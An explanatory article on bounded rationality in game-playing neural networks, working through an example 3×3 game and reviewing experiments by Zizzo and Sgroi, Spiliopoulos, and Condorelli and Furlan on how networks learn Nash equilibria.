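# Bounded rationality in neural networks that play normal-form games

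## Games, equilibrium and the ways a player can fall short of it

Bounded rationality means choosing something worse than the best available option because the chooser has too little computation, information or experience to find the best one. The idea began in economics as a correction to theories about people, and it is now also used to study neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A researcher can fix a network's size, information, goal and opponents, let it play strategic games, and measure how far its choices are from those game theory prescribes.

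Experiments on whether neural networks can learn to solve games have reached opposite conclusions. In *Bounded-Rational Behavior by Neural Networks in Normal Form Games*, Zizzo and Sgroi (2001) trained a small network on 2,000 games labelled with the right answer. On new games, it gave the exact answer about 60% of the time, and they concluded that the full solution was too hard for such a network to learn. In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2025) had two much larger networks play each other in about a billion games without labelled answers. The networks came close to the game-theoretic solution in nearly every new game.

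The two experiments differed in network size, amount of training, objective and opponent, so comparing them is not enough to tell which of these mattered. Anyone predicting how AI agents will deal with one another needs to know, because larger networks will lose the shortfall if small size causes it, but not if the objective or missing information does. A player who departs from equilibrium to take advantage of a weak opponent, however, has not fallen short.

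### One game, worked through

A *normal-form game* is a table that gives each player's payoff for every combination of simultaneously chosen actions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) builds every more complicated kind of game from normal-form games. In the example below, one player picks a row (T, M or D) and the other picks a column (L, C or R). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

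| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 9 | 9, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **M** | 9, 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 5 |
| **D** | 3, 4 | 2, 1 | 5, 6 |

A *best reply* is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy. If the column player chooses L, the row player's best reply is M, which earns 9. A player with a *pure strategy* always chooses the same action, while a player with a *mixed strategy* chooses at random with fixed probabilities, so strategies are then compared by their average payoffs. If the column player tosses a coin to choose between L and R, M earns 5.5 on average and T and D each earn 4, so M is again the best reply.

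A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Each player's strategy is therefore a best reply to the other's. The row player's best replies are M to L, T to C, and D to R. The column player's best replies are L to T, and R to either M or D. The two players' strategies are best replies to each other only in the cell (D, R), where the payoffs are 5 and 6.

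That search covers only pure strategies, but deleting dominated actions covers mixed ones as well. A *dominated action* gives a lower payoff than some other strategy whatever the opponent does, so a player who best-responds never uses it. Down the rows, C gives the column player 3, 2 and 1, while L gives 9, 4 and 4, so C can be deleted.

T can be eliminated next because tossing a coin between M and D gives the row player a higher average payoff against both remaining columns: 6 rather than 5 against L, and 3.5 rather than 3 against R. Neither action is enough alone, since M does worse than T against R and D does worse than T against L. C has to be eliminated first, because against C the coin toss averages 1.5 and T earns 9. Once T is eliminated, R gives the column player a higher payoff than L in both remaining rows, so L can be eliminated too. Against R, D then beats M by 5 to 2. This leaves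 (D, R) as the only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

Each step requires a player to trust the other's reasoning a little further. A row player who drops T relies on the column player to avoid C, and a column player who drops L relies on the row player to have worked that out. A player might see every payoff in the table and still stop partway through this reasoning.

Many games cannot be solved this way. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. If two players get 10 each for matching and nothing otherwise, there are three equilibria: both choose A, both choose B, or both toss a coin, which gives each player only 5 on average. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite normal-form game has at least one equilibrium, but his theorem does not determine which one the players will reach. One proposed criterion is risk dominance, which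 favours the safer equilibrium. An equilibrium is also not always a good outcome. In the earlier example, (T, L) would give the row player the same 5 and the column player 9 instead of 6.

### Two shortcuts

A player can avoid this chain of reasoning by assuming that the opponent chooses at random. The best reply is then the action with the highest average payoff, which is also the one with the highest total. The payoffs for T add up to 17, those for M to 12 and those for D to 10, so the row player chooses T. This is the *level-1 rule*, which Zizzo and Sgroi call "Naive".

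The *level-2 rule* is to play the best response to a level-1 opponent. A level-1 column player gets totals of 17 for L, 6 for C and 13 for R, and so chooses L. A level-2 row player therefore chooses M and expects a payoff of 9.

In the example, level-1 reasoning leads the row player to T, level-2 reasoning to M and equilibrium reasoning to D. Most games do not separate the three as clearly. When Zizzo and Sgroi compared simple rules on random 3×3 games with a single pure equilibrium, the level-2 rule picked the equilibrium action more often than any of the others. A player can therefore score well on a test of equilibrium play without doing anything like computing an equilibrium.

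The rule that earns most depends on the opponent. Against a level-1 column player, who chooses L, M earns 9, T earns 5 and the equilibrium action D earns only 3. Against an equilibrium player, who chooses R, D earns 5, T earns 3 and M, the level-2 choice, earns 2. Equilibrium play is the right benchmark for a player whose opponents also play the equilibrium. Zizzo and Sgroi met this condition by assuming that a large population of equilibrium players surrounded their one network.

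### Regret as a measure of distance

Counting how often a player picks the equilibrium action treats every miss alike. *Regret* takes account of the cost. It is the payoff a player loses by not giving the best reply to what the opponent did:

regret = (highest average payoff any action would have earned against the opponent's strategy) − (average payoff earned)

At (T, L) the row player earns 5 where M would have earned 9, so the regret is 4. The column player is already playing the best reply to T, so has no regret. To compare games with different stakes, Condorelli and Furlan divide each player's regret by the gap between that player's highest and lowest payoffs in the game, and take the larger result. The row player's payoffs run from 1 to 9, so this *maximum normalised regret* at (T, L) is 4/8, or 0.5. This measure is zero exactly when the players are in equilibrium.

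| How the two players choose | Average payoffs | Row regret | Column regret | Maximum normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both level 1: (T, L) | 5, 9 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both at random | 4.33, 4 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.21 |
| Both level 2: (M, L) | 9, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Equilibrium: (D, R) | 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two level-1 players have more regret than two players who choose blindly, even though they both earn more. Regret measures how much more a player could gain against this particular opponent, so it is a poor measure of how well the pair is doing. The level-2 pair has low regret, yet neither player uses the equilibrium action. Albrecht and colleagues warn more generally that when no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating, the payoffs may still lie arbitrarily far from those of any true equilibrium. A low average regret is good evidence that players respond well to each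 other, but a researcher also has to look at their strategies to show that they have found the equilibrium.

### What "bounded" can mean

The economist Herbert Simon set out the idea of bounded rationality in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. The paper criticized "economic man", the figure in economic theory who knows the options and their consequences and computes which is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, and proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power they have.

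One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. If offers come one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, the seller can sensibly set an acceptance price and take the first offer above it. Another example is chess, where eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 sequences. By searching only for clearly won positions, Simon reduced the lines to examine in two middle-game positions to fewer than 100. The phrase "bounded rationality" came later, in his 1957 book *Models of Man*.

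Applied to games, the phrase covers at least three different things.

One way is to follow a *rule of thumb*, a simple procedure that gives the right answer in some games and the wrong one in others. Zizzo and Sgroi interpret their network this way, and link it to Simon's idea of a satisfactory choice that need not be the best one. Such a player makes the same mistake every time. If D's payoff against R rose from 5 to 9, a level-1 row player would still choose T, because T's payoffs would total 17 and D's would total 14, even though the regret against an equilibrium opponent would have tripled from 2 to 6.

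A player can also make *noisy best replies*, choosing better actions more often but sometimes making mistakes, which are rarer when they would lose more payoff. A common formula makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(λ × payoff), where λ sets how sharply the player responds to payoffs. Facing L with λ = 0.5, the row player would choose M about 84% of the time, T 11% and D 4%. When λ is zero, the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows, the player's choices approach the exact best reply. If both players err in this way and each allows for the other's errors, they are in a quantal response equilibrium.

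A player can also fall short of equilibrium because of *limited computing capacity*. It cannot hold a rule good enough for every game, so greater accuracy in some games means less accuracy in others. Condorelli and Furlan interpret the small errors that remain in their networks as this kind of trade-off. The networks put a little probability on dominated actions, but almost none when the mistake could lower their payoff by more than 0.1. The interpretation is plausible, but noise would also produce fewer errors where errors reduce the payoff more. Changing the size of the network and checking whether the errors shrink would help tell the two explanations apart.

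The readings also overlap. A rule of thumb describes what a player does, and limited capacity or missing information may be the reason the player does it. When Condorelli and Furlan withheld the opponent's payoffs from their networks, the networks converged on the level-1 rule, which picks the action with the highest average payoff against a random opponent. If the two players' payoffs are drawn independently, a player who cannot see the opponent's payoffs can do no better than this. So a network that chooses T in the example may be too small, badly trained or uninformed, and we cannot tell which from that choice alone.

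### How a neural network plays and learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called *weights*. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common function replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

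The network takes a 3×3 game as a list of 18 numbers, nine payoffs for each player. Hidden layers, which sit between input and output, transform the list, and in Condorelli and Furlan's design the last layer produces three scores, one for each action. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all three exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for T, M and D become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's output is therefore a mixed strategy. Because exponentials are never zero, softmax can only approach a pure strategy, as closely as the computer's rounding allows.

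Even a tiny network of this design, with one hidden layer of 36 units, has 795 weights, including bias terms. Condorelli and Furlan's networks for 3×3 games have about 1.85 million each.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the network's output is. The loss therefore sets the training objective. Zizzo and Sgroi used the gap between the output and the equilibrium action, which requires solving the games beforehand. Condorelli and Furlan used the square of the network's regret, which requires only the payoffs and the opponent's strategy.

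*Gradient descent* then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate sets the step size. The backpropagation algorithm finds all the slopes in a single pass from the last layer back to the first.

The example game can illustrate one such step if the three scores 2, 1 and 0 are the only adjustable numbers and the column player chooses L. The row player's average payoff is about 5.8 and the best reply, M, would give 9, so the regret is 3.2. One step on squared regret with a learning rate of 0.1 raises M's score by about 0.50 and lowers those of T and D by 0.34 and 0.16. The probability of M rises from 24% to 42%. The step favours M because M's payoff is above the player's current average, even though no label identified M as the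 best reply.

Squaring the regret affects whether play settles down. Condorelli and Furlan report that it does not when networks maximise payoff directly. Minimising squared regret moves the network in the same direction but multiplies each step by twice the current regret, so the steps get smaller as the player nears a best reply.

Training can fail even when the network is large enough. A network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. This theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so it can stop at a *local minimum*, where every small change makes the loss worse although much better weights exist elsewhere. Zizzo and Sgroi note that a researcher could force bounded rationality on a network by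 giving it fewer hidden units, but they attribute their own network's shortfall to the learning method.

### A new game every round, or the same game again

Researchers train game-playing networks in two quite different settings.

In *learning across games*, every round has a new payoff table. Condorelli and Furlan calculate that there is almost no chance of the same preferences appearing twice in their training, so memorising answers is useless. The network has to learn a general rule for turning tables into strategies, and the natural test is to use tables it has not seen in training. Since each game occurs only once, a player has no reason to build a reputation or punish anyone. Most of the earlier work that Zizzo and Sgroi discuss studied how players reach equilibrium in one particular game, which leaves open how they would play a new one.

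If the opponent is also learning, the best reply keeps changing. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh (2025) call this a moving target. Suppose both players in the example start with the level-1 choices T and L, then take turns switching to a best reply. The row player switches to M, the column player to R, and the row player to D. This is the equilibrium, so the process stops. In rock-paper-scissors, the same procedure cycles forever.

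In a *repeated game*, the same players use the same table many times, and a strategy can depend on the whole history of play. The most famous example is tit-for-tat, from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player cooperates if the other cooperated in the last round and defects if the other defected. The network may not need to see the table, since it can learn from the payoffs it receives. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, players may behave differently near the end, because fewer future payoffs are at stake.

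Repetition changes what counts as an equilibrium. Folk theorems establish, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. In the example, the players could alternate between (T, L) and (M, L), and both play (D, R) forever if either breaks the pattern. Alternating gives the row player an average of 7 and the column player 6.5, compared with 5 and 6 from (D, R). The threat of returning to (D, R) is enough to keep patient players to the pattern, so the arrangement is an equilibrium of the repeated game. A row player who chooses T against L in a single round makes a serious mistake, with a normalised regret of 0.5. In the repeated game, the same choice has the same one-round regret but may be part of an arrangement that benefits both players.

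## A network taught the equilibrium of 2,000 games

The economists Daniel Zizzo and Daniel Sgroi asked what an inexperienced player would learn by watching others play well. They imagined an infant who plays many different games, first with parents and then with more and more people, without ever studying game theory. In their model, a small neural network took the infant's place and learned from a list of solved games. Their working paper appeared in 2000 and 2001, followed by two journal articles. Sgroi and Zizzo (2007), in *Neural networks and bounded rationality*, described the network's success rate as similar to that of people in laboratory experiments. Sgroi and Zizzo (2009), in *Learning to play 3×3 games*, concentrated on the rules the network had developed.

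### Training on solved games

The games were 3×3 tables with random payoffs between 0 and 1. Zizzo and Sgroi used only tables with exactly one pure equilibrium, because their training method requires a single right answer for each example. The network always played as the row player. It took in the 18 payoffs, passed them through a hidden layer of 36 units and then a second hidden layer, and produced two numbers between 0 and 1. The pair (1, 0) stood for the top row, (0, 1) for the middle row and (0, 0) for the bottom row. This code cannot express a mixed strategy, so an output of (0.5, 0) is an undecided answer rather than a choice to play top and bottom with equal probability.

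At each step, the program picked one of 2,000 labelled games at random, compared the network's output with the label and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. Every 100 games, it checked the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared difference between output and label) and stopped training if the error was below a threshold of 0.1, 0.05 or 0.02.

Zizzo and Sgroi trained the network 360 times, once for each combination of three learning rates, four settings of momentum (which carries part of each weight change over into the next) and 30 random starting points. Every run reached an error of 0.1 or less, except at very high momentum.

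### Scores on new games

Each trained network then played 2,000 games that it had not seen. Its outputs were rarely exactly 0 or 1, so Zizzo and Sgroi counted an answer as correct if each output was within a set tolerance of the right value. They reported results for three tolerances. Suppose the right answer is the top row, (1, 0). With a tolerance of 0.05, an output of (0.97, 0.02) counts as correct, but (0.8, 0.1) does not. A tolerance of 0.25 accepts both. With a tolerance of 0.5, each number only has to fall on the right side of one half, so (0.6, 0.4) also counts.

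| Training stopped at an error of | Correct within 0.05 | Correct within 0.25 | Correct within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 64.1% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| 0.02 | 66.7% | 75.5% | 80.0% |

The network had clearly learned something, since a player who picked rows at random would be right a third of the time. Average scores varied by less than one percentage point with the learning rate and by less than two with momentum.

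Longer training raised the exact score by almost seven points but left the loosest score unchanged. It moved the network's outputs closer to the answers they already tended towards. However long it trained, the network still got about one new game in five wrong, even under the loosest scoring. Zizzo and Sgroi took this limit as support for their theory that the network could not learn the full equilibrium rule.

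### Which rule the network followed

To find out what the network had learned instead, Zizzo and Sgroi compared its choices with those of eight simpler rules. They used 30 networks that differed only in their random starting points. When a rule allowed several actions, they assumed it chose among them at random.

| Rule | How it chooses a row | Picks the equilibrium action | Predicts the network's choice, within 0.05 |
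|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Best reply to a level-1 opponent | 88% | 76% |
| Repeated deletion | Deletes both players' dominated actions until none remain | 75% | 57% |
| Level 1 | Highest total payoff | 67% | 56% |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the answer to the most similar training game | 63% | 51% |
| Highest payoff | Row with the largest single payoff | 62% | 50% |
| One round of deletion | Assumes that the opponent avoids dominated actions, then avoids its own | 62% | 50% |
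| Minmax | Best reply to the column that limits the row player most | 59% | 47% |
| Dominance only | Looks for a row that beats the others in every column | 47% | 42% |

The equilibrium rule, which the network had been taught, predicted 67% of its choices, fewer than level 2 did. The nearest-neighbour rule predicted them poorly, which suggests that the network was not just looking up the most similar game it had seen. The network did best in the 18% of games where one row beats the others in every column, giving the exact answer 81% of the time.

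The size of level 2's lead is doubtful because the published percentages are inconsistent. Level 2 and the equilibrium rule disagree in fewer than 12% of the test games, and one can predict better than the other only in those games. Under exact scoring, level 2 leads by about 10 points, so the network must have made the level-2 choice, against the equilibrium, in at least 10% of all games. The loosest scoring counts all of those choices and more, yet the lead drops below 5 points, so the network must also have chosen the equilibrium action over level 2 in at least 5% of games. The two rules would then have to disagree in at least 15% of games, which is more than the reported 12%. Either a figure is wrong or the scoring differed between the rules. Level 2 leads at all three tolerances, so its first place is more certain than the size of its lead.

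Zizzo and Sgroi also ran a regression, which estimates how the network's error varies with each feature of a game when the other features stay the same. The error was 0.134 lower in games where level 2 picks the equilibrium action, and 0.10 lower where level 1 does. Agreement with the nearest-neighbour rule lowered the error by 0.08, and it was only 0.03 to 0.04 lower in games that can be solved by deleting dominated actions.

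The error also depended on the payoffs. It would fall by about 0.40 if the network's own equilibrium payoff rose from 0 to 1, and by 0.14 if the other player's did. It would rise by 0.28 if the best payoff available from deviating rose by the same amount. Zizzo and Sgroi describe the network as going for high numbers and as feeling temptation.

A less psychological explanation also fits these payoff effects. The correct row is better by a wide margin when the equilibrium payoff is high and deviating yields little, but when the two payoffs are close, a tiny change in the table can change the correct answer. *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an arbitrarily small change to one payoff moves the only equilibrium to a different action. A network's output changes smoothly with the payoffs, so it will tend to be wrong or undecided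 near such a point. Training on labels penalizes a miss there as heavily as any other, although the player would lose almost nothing by it. Part of the network's apparent shortfall may therefore come from a training objective that ignores how much payoff each mistake loses. Zizzo and Sgroi did not report regret, the payoff a player loses by not choosing the best action, so the size of that part is unknown.

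### Games with several pure equilibria, or none

Zizzo and Sgroi also tested the networks on types of games absent from the training set. They assembled 2,000 games with more than one pure equilibrium, 1,900 with two and 100 with three. They called a choice "decided" if both outputs were within 0.25 of the code for one row. About 85% of choices were decided, compared with 90% in games with a single pure equilibrium.

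Thirty networks trained on the same games tended to pick the same row. Thirty networks that were each trained on their own set of 2,000 games did too, but agreed slightly less. Both groups agreed far more than they would have by choosing randomly between the equilibrium rows. The networks' strongest tendency was to pick the row that a level-2 player would choose, followed by the level-1 row. Their tendency to pick the equilibrium with the highest total payoff for the two players was weaker.

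Zizzo and Sgroi call these shared choices focal points and conclude that the networks can coordinate. But every network played as the row player, so their agreement is evidence that they had learned similar rules, not that a row player and a column player would end up in the same equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If both choose B, these payoffs are swapped, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. A level-1 row player chooses A and a level-1 column player chooses B. A level-2 player best responds to a level-1 opponent, so a level-2 row player chooses B and a level-2 column player chooses A. Two level-2 players therefore get nothing, even though they follow the same rule.

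In games whose only equilibria are mixed, the networks still played a single row in 83% of cases, and level 2 and level 1 again helped to predict which row. An opponent who knew the network's rule could exploit it. More computing power would not have changed this, because no training label was a mixed strategy and the output code could not represent one.

### The argument that the rule cannot be learned

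Zizzo and Sgroi also argued on theoretical grounds that the network was bound to fall short. Since a large enough network can represent the rule, they saw three possible sources of failure: too few hidden units, randomness in the right answers, or a learning method that does not find good weights. They concentrated on the learning method because a researcher can always add units and the right answers in these games are not random.

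The econometrician Halbert White had proved that backpropagation can get stuck at a local minimum or at a saddle point, a flat place from which the error still falls in some direction. It can also diverge, and it is not guaranteed to come near the best weights. Other researchers had shown that the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of weights. Zizzo and Sgroi infer that the chance of finding the best weights is probably exponentially small.

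Zizzo and Sgroi then cite a textbook theorem that training networks of this kind is *NP-hard*. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They conclude that backpropagation cannot learn the equilibrium rule in polynomial time. They accept that methods with more guessing and searching could succeed, but consider those methods implausible as models of a brain.

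In their account, the network learns a *local error-minimising algorithm*, a rule that gives the equilibrium answer in some games but not in all. This is attractive because the rule of thumb emerges from learning, whereas many models of bounded rationality assume one. But the definition is so broad that it also covers always picking the top row, which is right in some games and wrong in others. Partial success is therefore no evidence that training stopped at a local minimum.

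### What the hardness theorem leaves open

A hardness theorem of this kind describes the worst case. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) discuss a classic example, a network with only two hidden units. Deciding whether any weights can make it fit a given list of labelled examples is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. They point out that this does not make every practical training problem hard. The theorem covers every possible list of labels, including contrived ones, and labels that follow a simple rule may be far easier to fit. It also describes how difficulty grows with size, whereas Zizzo and Sgroi used one size of game and one size of network.

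Zizzo and Sgroi wanted the network to learn a simple procedure that marks each player's best replies and looks for the cell with both marks. In a 3×3 game, placing the marks takes 12 comparisons. For larger tables, Condorelli and Furlan note that the number of comparisons grows at most with the square of the number of actions. Zizzo and Sgroi call the procedure "trivial" in a footnote. Mixed equilibria, by contrast, become hard to compute in large games, but the training labels never included one.

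It is even possible to build the rule into a network by hand:

1. In the first hidden layer, nine units compare the row player's payoffs pair by pair within each column, and nine more compare the column player's payoffs within each row.
2. In the second hidden layer, six units stand for the cells in the top and middle rows. Each switches on if its cell wins all four of its comparisons.
3. The first output switches on if any top-row cell does, and the second if any middle-row cell does. If both outputs stay off, the answer is the bottom row.

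With large enough weights, such a network gives the right answer in every game except near ties. It needs 18 units in its first hidden layer, and Zizzo and Sgroi's network had 36, so a shortage of units in that layer cannot explain the result. Gradient descent might still fail to find such weights.

Hardness does not imply bad local minima either. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks. These can represent rules that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time, but Furman and colleagues proved that whenever the network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is also a global one. The difficulty can come from very flat saddle points instead. Ordinary neural networks can have bad local minima, so the proof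 does not rule them out in Zizzo and Sgroi's case, but it does show that their existence has to be established separately from hardness.

### Too few examples?

The training error is more direct evidence against a bad local minimum. A network that chose the wrong row in one training game out of 100 and was perfect in the rest would have an error of about 0.1, so a run that met even the loosest stopping rule was getting nearly all of its recent training games right. A lucky block of 100 games could have stopped a run slightly early, but a network that was wrong a fifth of the time, as these networks were on new games, would practically never have such a block.

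The networks fitted their training games but did not do well on new ones, whereas a network stuck at a bad local minimum would have done badly on both. They must also have learned more than level 2, because a network that only followed level 2 would have been wrong in roughly 12% of the training games, with an error of about 0.35, and training would have continued. The networks must have learned most of these exceptions to level 2, but in a way that helped little in other games.

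*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that "optimization success alone does not guarantee statistical success." Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar likewise separate the questions of whether a network can represent a rule, whether training can find it, and whether the available examples are enough to determine it. Zizzo and Sgroi blamed training, but their results point more towards a lack of examples. Two thousand games cover very few of the possible payoff tables. Even if each of the 18 payoffs could only be "high" or "low", there would be 262,144 different tables, more than 100 for every game in the training set.

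Duan and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They proved that, with enough sample games, a learner can come as close as desired to the best performance its class of functions allows. The number of games needed grows only polynomially with the precision. Their proof assumes that the learner finds the best weights for its sample, so it does not show whether gradient descent can find them.

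Duan and colleagues trained a network on almost 18,000 games from a single family, and it did about as well on new games from that family as on the training games. But the games in each family shared a structure. In one family, for example, every game described price competition between firms. A new game therefore resembled the old ones much more than one random table resembles another. They also used a far larger network and trained it on regret instead of labels.

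Later results have disproved the prediction that networks would not learn the equilibrium rule. Condorelli and Furlan's networks did most of their learning about pure equilibria within 250,000 games, and Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *NfgTransformer*, reported record results with a network designed for solving normal-form games. Because these projects also changed the network and the training method, the effect of more examples alone is unclear.

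Zizzo and Sgroi never varied the number of training games. The obvious experiment would be to train their original network on 20,000 or 200,000 labelled games. If its success rate on new games then rose well above 80%, a lack of examples had been limiting its performance. If it could no longer fit the games it was trained on, the limit would be the network's size or gradient descent, and the case for their diagnosis would be much stronger.

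## A population of small networks learning from one another

Zizzo and Sgroi's network learned from players who always chose the equilibrium action, but most learners have no such teachers. A network that can learn the equilibrium from labelled answers might never find it if the other players are also untrained. The economist Leonidas Spiliopoulos made this point in *Neural networks as a learning paradigm for general normal form games* (2009) and tested it by having ten untrained networks learn only by playing one another.

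### Learning from the opponent's last move

In each round, the program paired the ten networks at random and gave them new games with random payoffs between −1 and 1. Each run lasted a million rounds and used either 2×2 or 3×3 games. Since nobody had to label a right answer, the games could have several pure equilibria or none. Each network produced a probability for every action, and the program drew the network's move from those probabilities.

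After the game, each network received its opponent's move. The best reply to that move became the training target, and the network took one gradient descent step towards it. Spiliopoulos took this principle from the economist Reinhard Selten. An archer applies the same principle by aiming further to the right after missing to the left.

The right answer for a given table therefore changes as the opponents learn, just as the row player's best reply in the example game went from M to D once the column player switched from L to R. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which deals with systems of several agents learning at once, notes that this is a bigger problem the less information the agents have about each other's strategies. These networks had very little, because they could not identify which of the nine others they were facing and their only memory of past games was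 in their weights. The right answer was also noisy, because an opponent that mixes can make different answers right for the same table.

The noise may have helped. Zizzo and Sgroi had worried that gradient descent would get stuck at a local minimum, but Spiliopoulos argued that constantly changing games and opponents would eventually move a network out of it. He ran the 3-layer population ten times from different starting weights, for 100,000 rounds each. The average choices of any two populations had a rank correlation above 0.99, and changing the learning rate made just as little difference. Averaging over ten networks hides differences between individuals, and all the runs could have shared the same fault. Still, unlucky starting weights are a poor explanation for the shortfalls described below.

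### How often the networks reached an equilibrium

The first populations consisted of ten networks of the same design, with three hidden layers of 50 units. This is how often both players' moves formed a pure equilibrium after a million rounds:

| Pure equilibria in the game | 2×2 games | 2×2, random play | 3×3 games | 3×3, random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 25% | 62% | 11% |
| Two | 75% | 50% | 58% | 22% |
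| Three | – | – | 52% | 33% |

The 2×2 networks had almost solved the games with one pure equilibrium. In these games at least one player has a *dominant action*, which is the best reply whatever the opponent does. The networks chose their dominant actions 99% of the time and the best reply to an opponent's dominant action 97% of the time. Spiliopoulos (2015) points out in *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games* that once both players always choose a pure equilibrium, the learning error is zero and the weights stop changing.

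The learning rule gives much less guidance in games with two pure equilibria. In the earlier game, for example, both players get 10 for matching. If every network chooses A 70% of the time, A is the right answer in 70% of rounds and B in 30%, so the average learning step leaves the probabilities unchanged. Spiliopoulos observed the networks swinging between equilibria, though they usually favoured the risk-dominant one. When he tried a population of only two networks, which always played each other, they reached an equilibrium in 77% of these games, so having a regular partner hardly helped.

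*Interactive learning in 2×2 normal form games by neural network agents* (Spiliopoulos, 2012) also reports that hidden layers were essential even in 2×2 games. When the training games included equal numbers with no, one and two pure equilibria, networks without hidden layers reached the equilibrium in games with one pure equilibrium only 41% of the time, compared with 92% for the three-layer networks. In games with two pure equilibria, they did no better than chance. A network without hidden layers scores each action by a weighted sum of the payoffs, so the weight on one payoff cannot depend on the value of another. But which of a player's own payoffs matter depends on what the opponent prefers.

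### A run that stopped too early

The 3×3 results look much worse partly because the 62% counts a miss by either player. If the misses were independent, each player would have chosen the equilibrium action about 79% of the time. That is close to the 80% that Zizzo and Sgroi found with their loosest scoring, although the networks in this population were not trained on labelled answers. The comparison is rough because one experiment scored the network's output and the other scored moves drawn at random from the output.

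The networks chose their own dominant actions 93% of the time in 3×3 games. When the opponent had a dominant action, they gave the best reply to it 82% of the time. This takes one more step of reasoning, since the player first has to work out what the opponent will do.

Both players were also more likely to reach a pure equilibrium when there were bad actions to rule out. They reached one 44% of the time when neither player had such an action, 57% when one did and 70% when both did. Spiliopoulos describes these games as having dominant actions in one place and dominated actions in another. "Dominated" is more likely to be right, because if each player chooses a dominant action 93% of the time, both must do so in at least 85% of games, well above the reported 70%.

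These percentages may understate what such networks can eventually learn, because in the 3×3 run payoffs and equilibrium play were still rising at a roughly constant rate when the million rounds ended. Spiliopoulos wrote that the networks needed many more rounds to settle, and that he lacked the memory and computing time to continue. Condorelli and Furlan's more successful networks had about 300 times as many weights and played a thousand times as many games, though they also had the advantage of seeing the opponent's whole mixed strategy.

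### What larger networks learned

To study the effect of size, Spiliopoulos trained a second population of ten networks, each with a different design. The smallest had no hidden layer, and the largest was the three-layer network from the first population. The table gives results for seven of them in 3×3 games. The number of weights follows from each network's design and includes the bias terms.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Chooses own dominant action | Best reply to opponent's dominant action | Reaches a single pure equilibrium with its partner | Average payoff |
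|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 88% | 46% | 32% | 0.146 |
| One of 5 units | 113 | 88% | 52% | 34% | 0.162 |
| One of 20 | 443 | 92% | 65% | 39% | 0.198 |
| Two of 20 | 863 | 93% | 72% | 43% | 0.197 |
| One of 50 | 1,103 | 93% | 68% | 41% | 0.214 |
| Two of 50 | 3,653 | 94% | 75% | 44% | 0.208 |
| Three of 50 | 6,203 | 96% | 77% | 44% | 0.206 |

Even the smallest network was good at choosing its own dominant action. A dominant action always has the highest total payoff, so a player can find it by adding up its own payoffs for each action. Size mattered much more for replies to the opponent's dominant action, which rose from 46% to 77% as network size increased.

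Two layers of 20 units gave better replies than one layer of 50, with fewer weights, perhaps because one layer helps to work out the opponent's move and the next helps to find the reply. A third layer added at most two points, and extra layers of five units added almost nothing. In 2×2 games, a single layer of five units was enough to raise correct replies from 68% to 87%, so whether a network is "small" depends on the game.

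The case for a capacity limit is weakened because these networks, too, had not finished learning. Every network played the same million rounds, so the larger ones may have learned more from each game. With enough training, a small network might catch up, or it might level off far below the others, and the final scores don't show which. Better reasoning also stopped raising payoffs at some point, as the network with one layer of 50 units earned slightly more than the two larger ones. There was only one network of each design, though, so differences this small may be due to chance.

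### A strong network among weaker ones

In the mixed population, the three-layer network and its partner reached a single pure equilibrium in 44% of games, compared with 62% for three-layer networks in the uniform population. Part of this drop comes from the partners' mistakes, since both players have to choose the right action. But the three-layer network also played worse itself, giving the best reply to an opponent's dominant action 77% of the time instead of 82%.

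Spiliopoulos's explanation is that a network has less incentive to learn equilibrium play when it faces weaker opponents. The weakest networks in the mixed population mostly followed the level-1 rule, and against such opponents a level-2 choice can earn more than the equilibrium action, as it does in the example game. Consistent with this explanation, the large network relied on level 2 more, relative to levels 3 and 4, than networks of the same size did when they played one another.

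How often the large network chose its own dominant actions supports this explanation. A dominant action is best against any opponent, so weaker opponents give a player no reason to abandon it. In the mixed population, the large network chose its dominant actions slightly more often, 96% of the time instead of 93%, and got worse only at choices that depended on the opponent.

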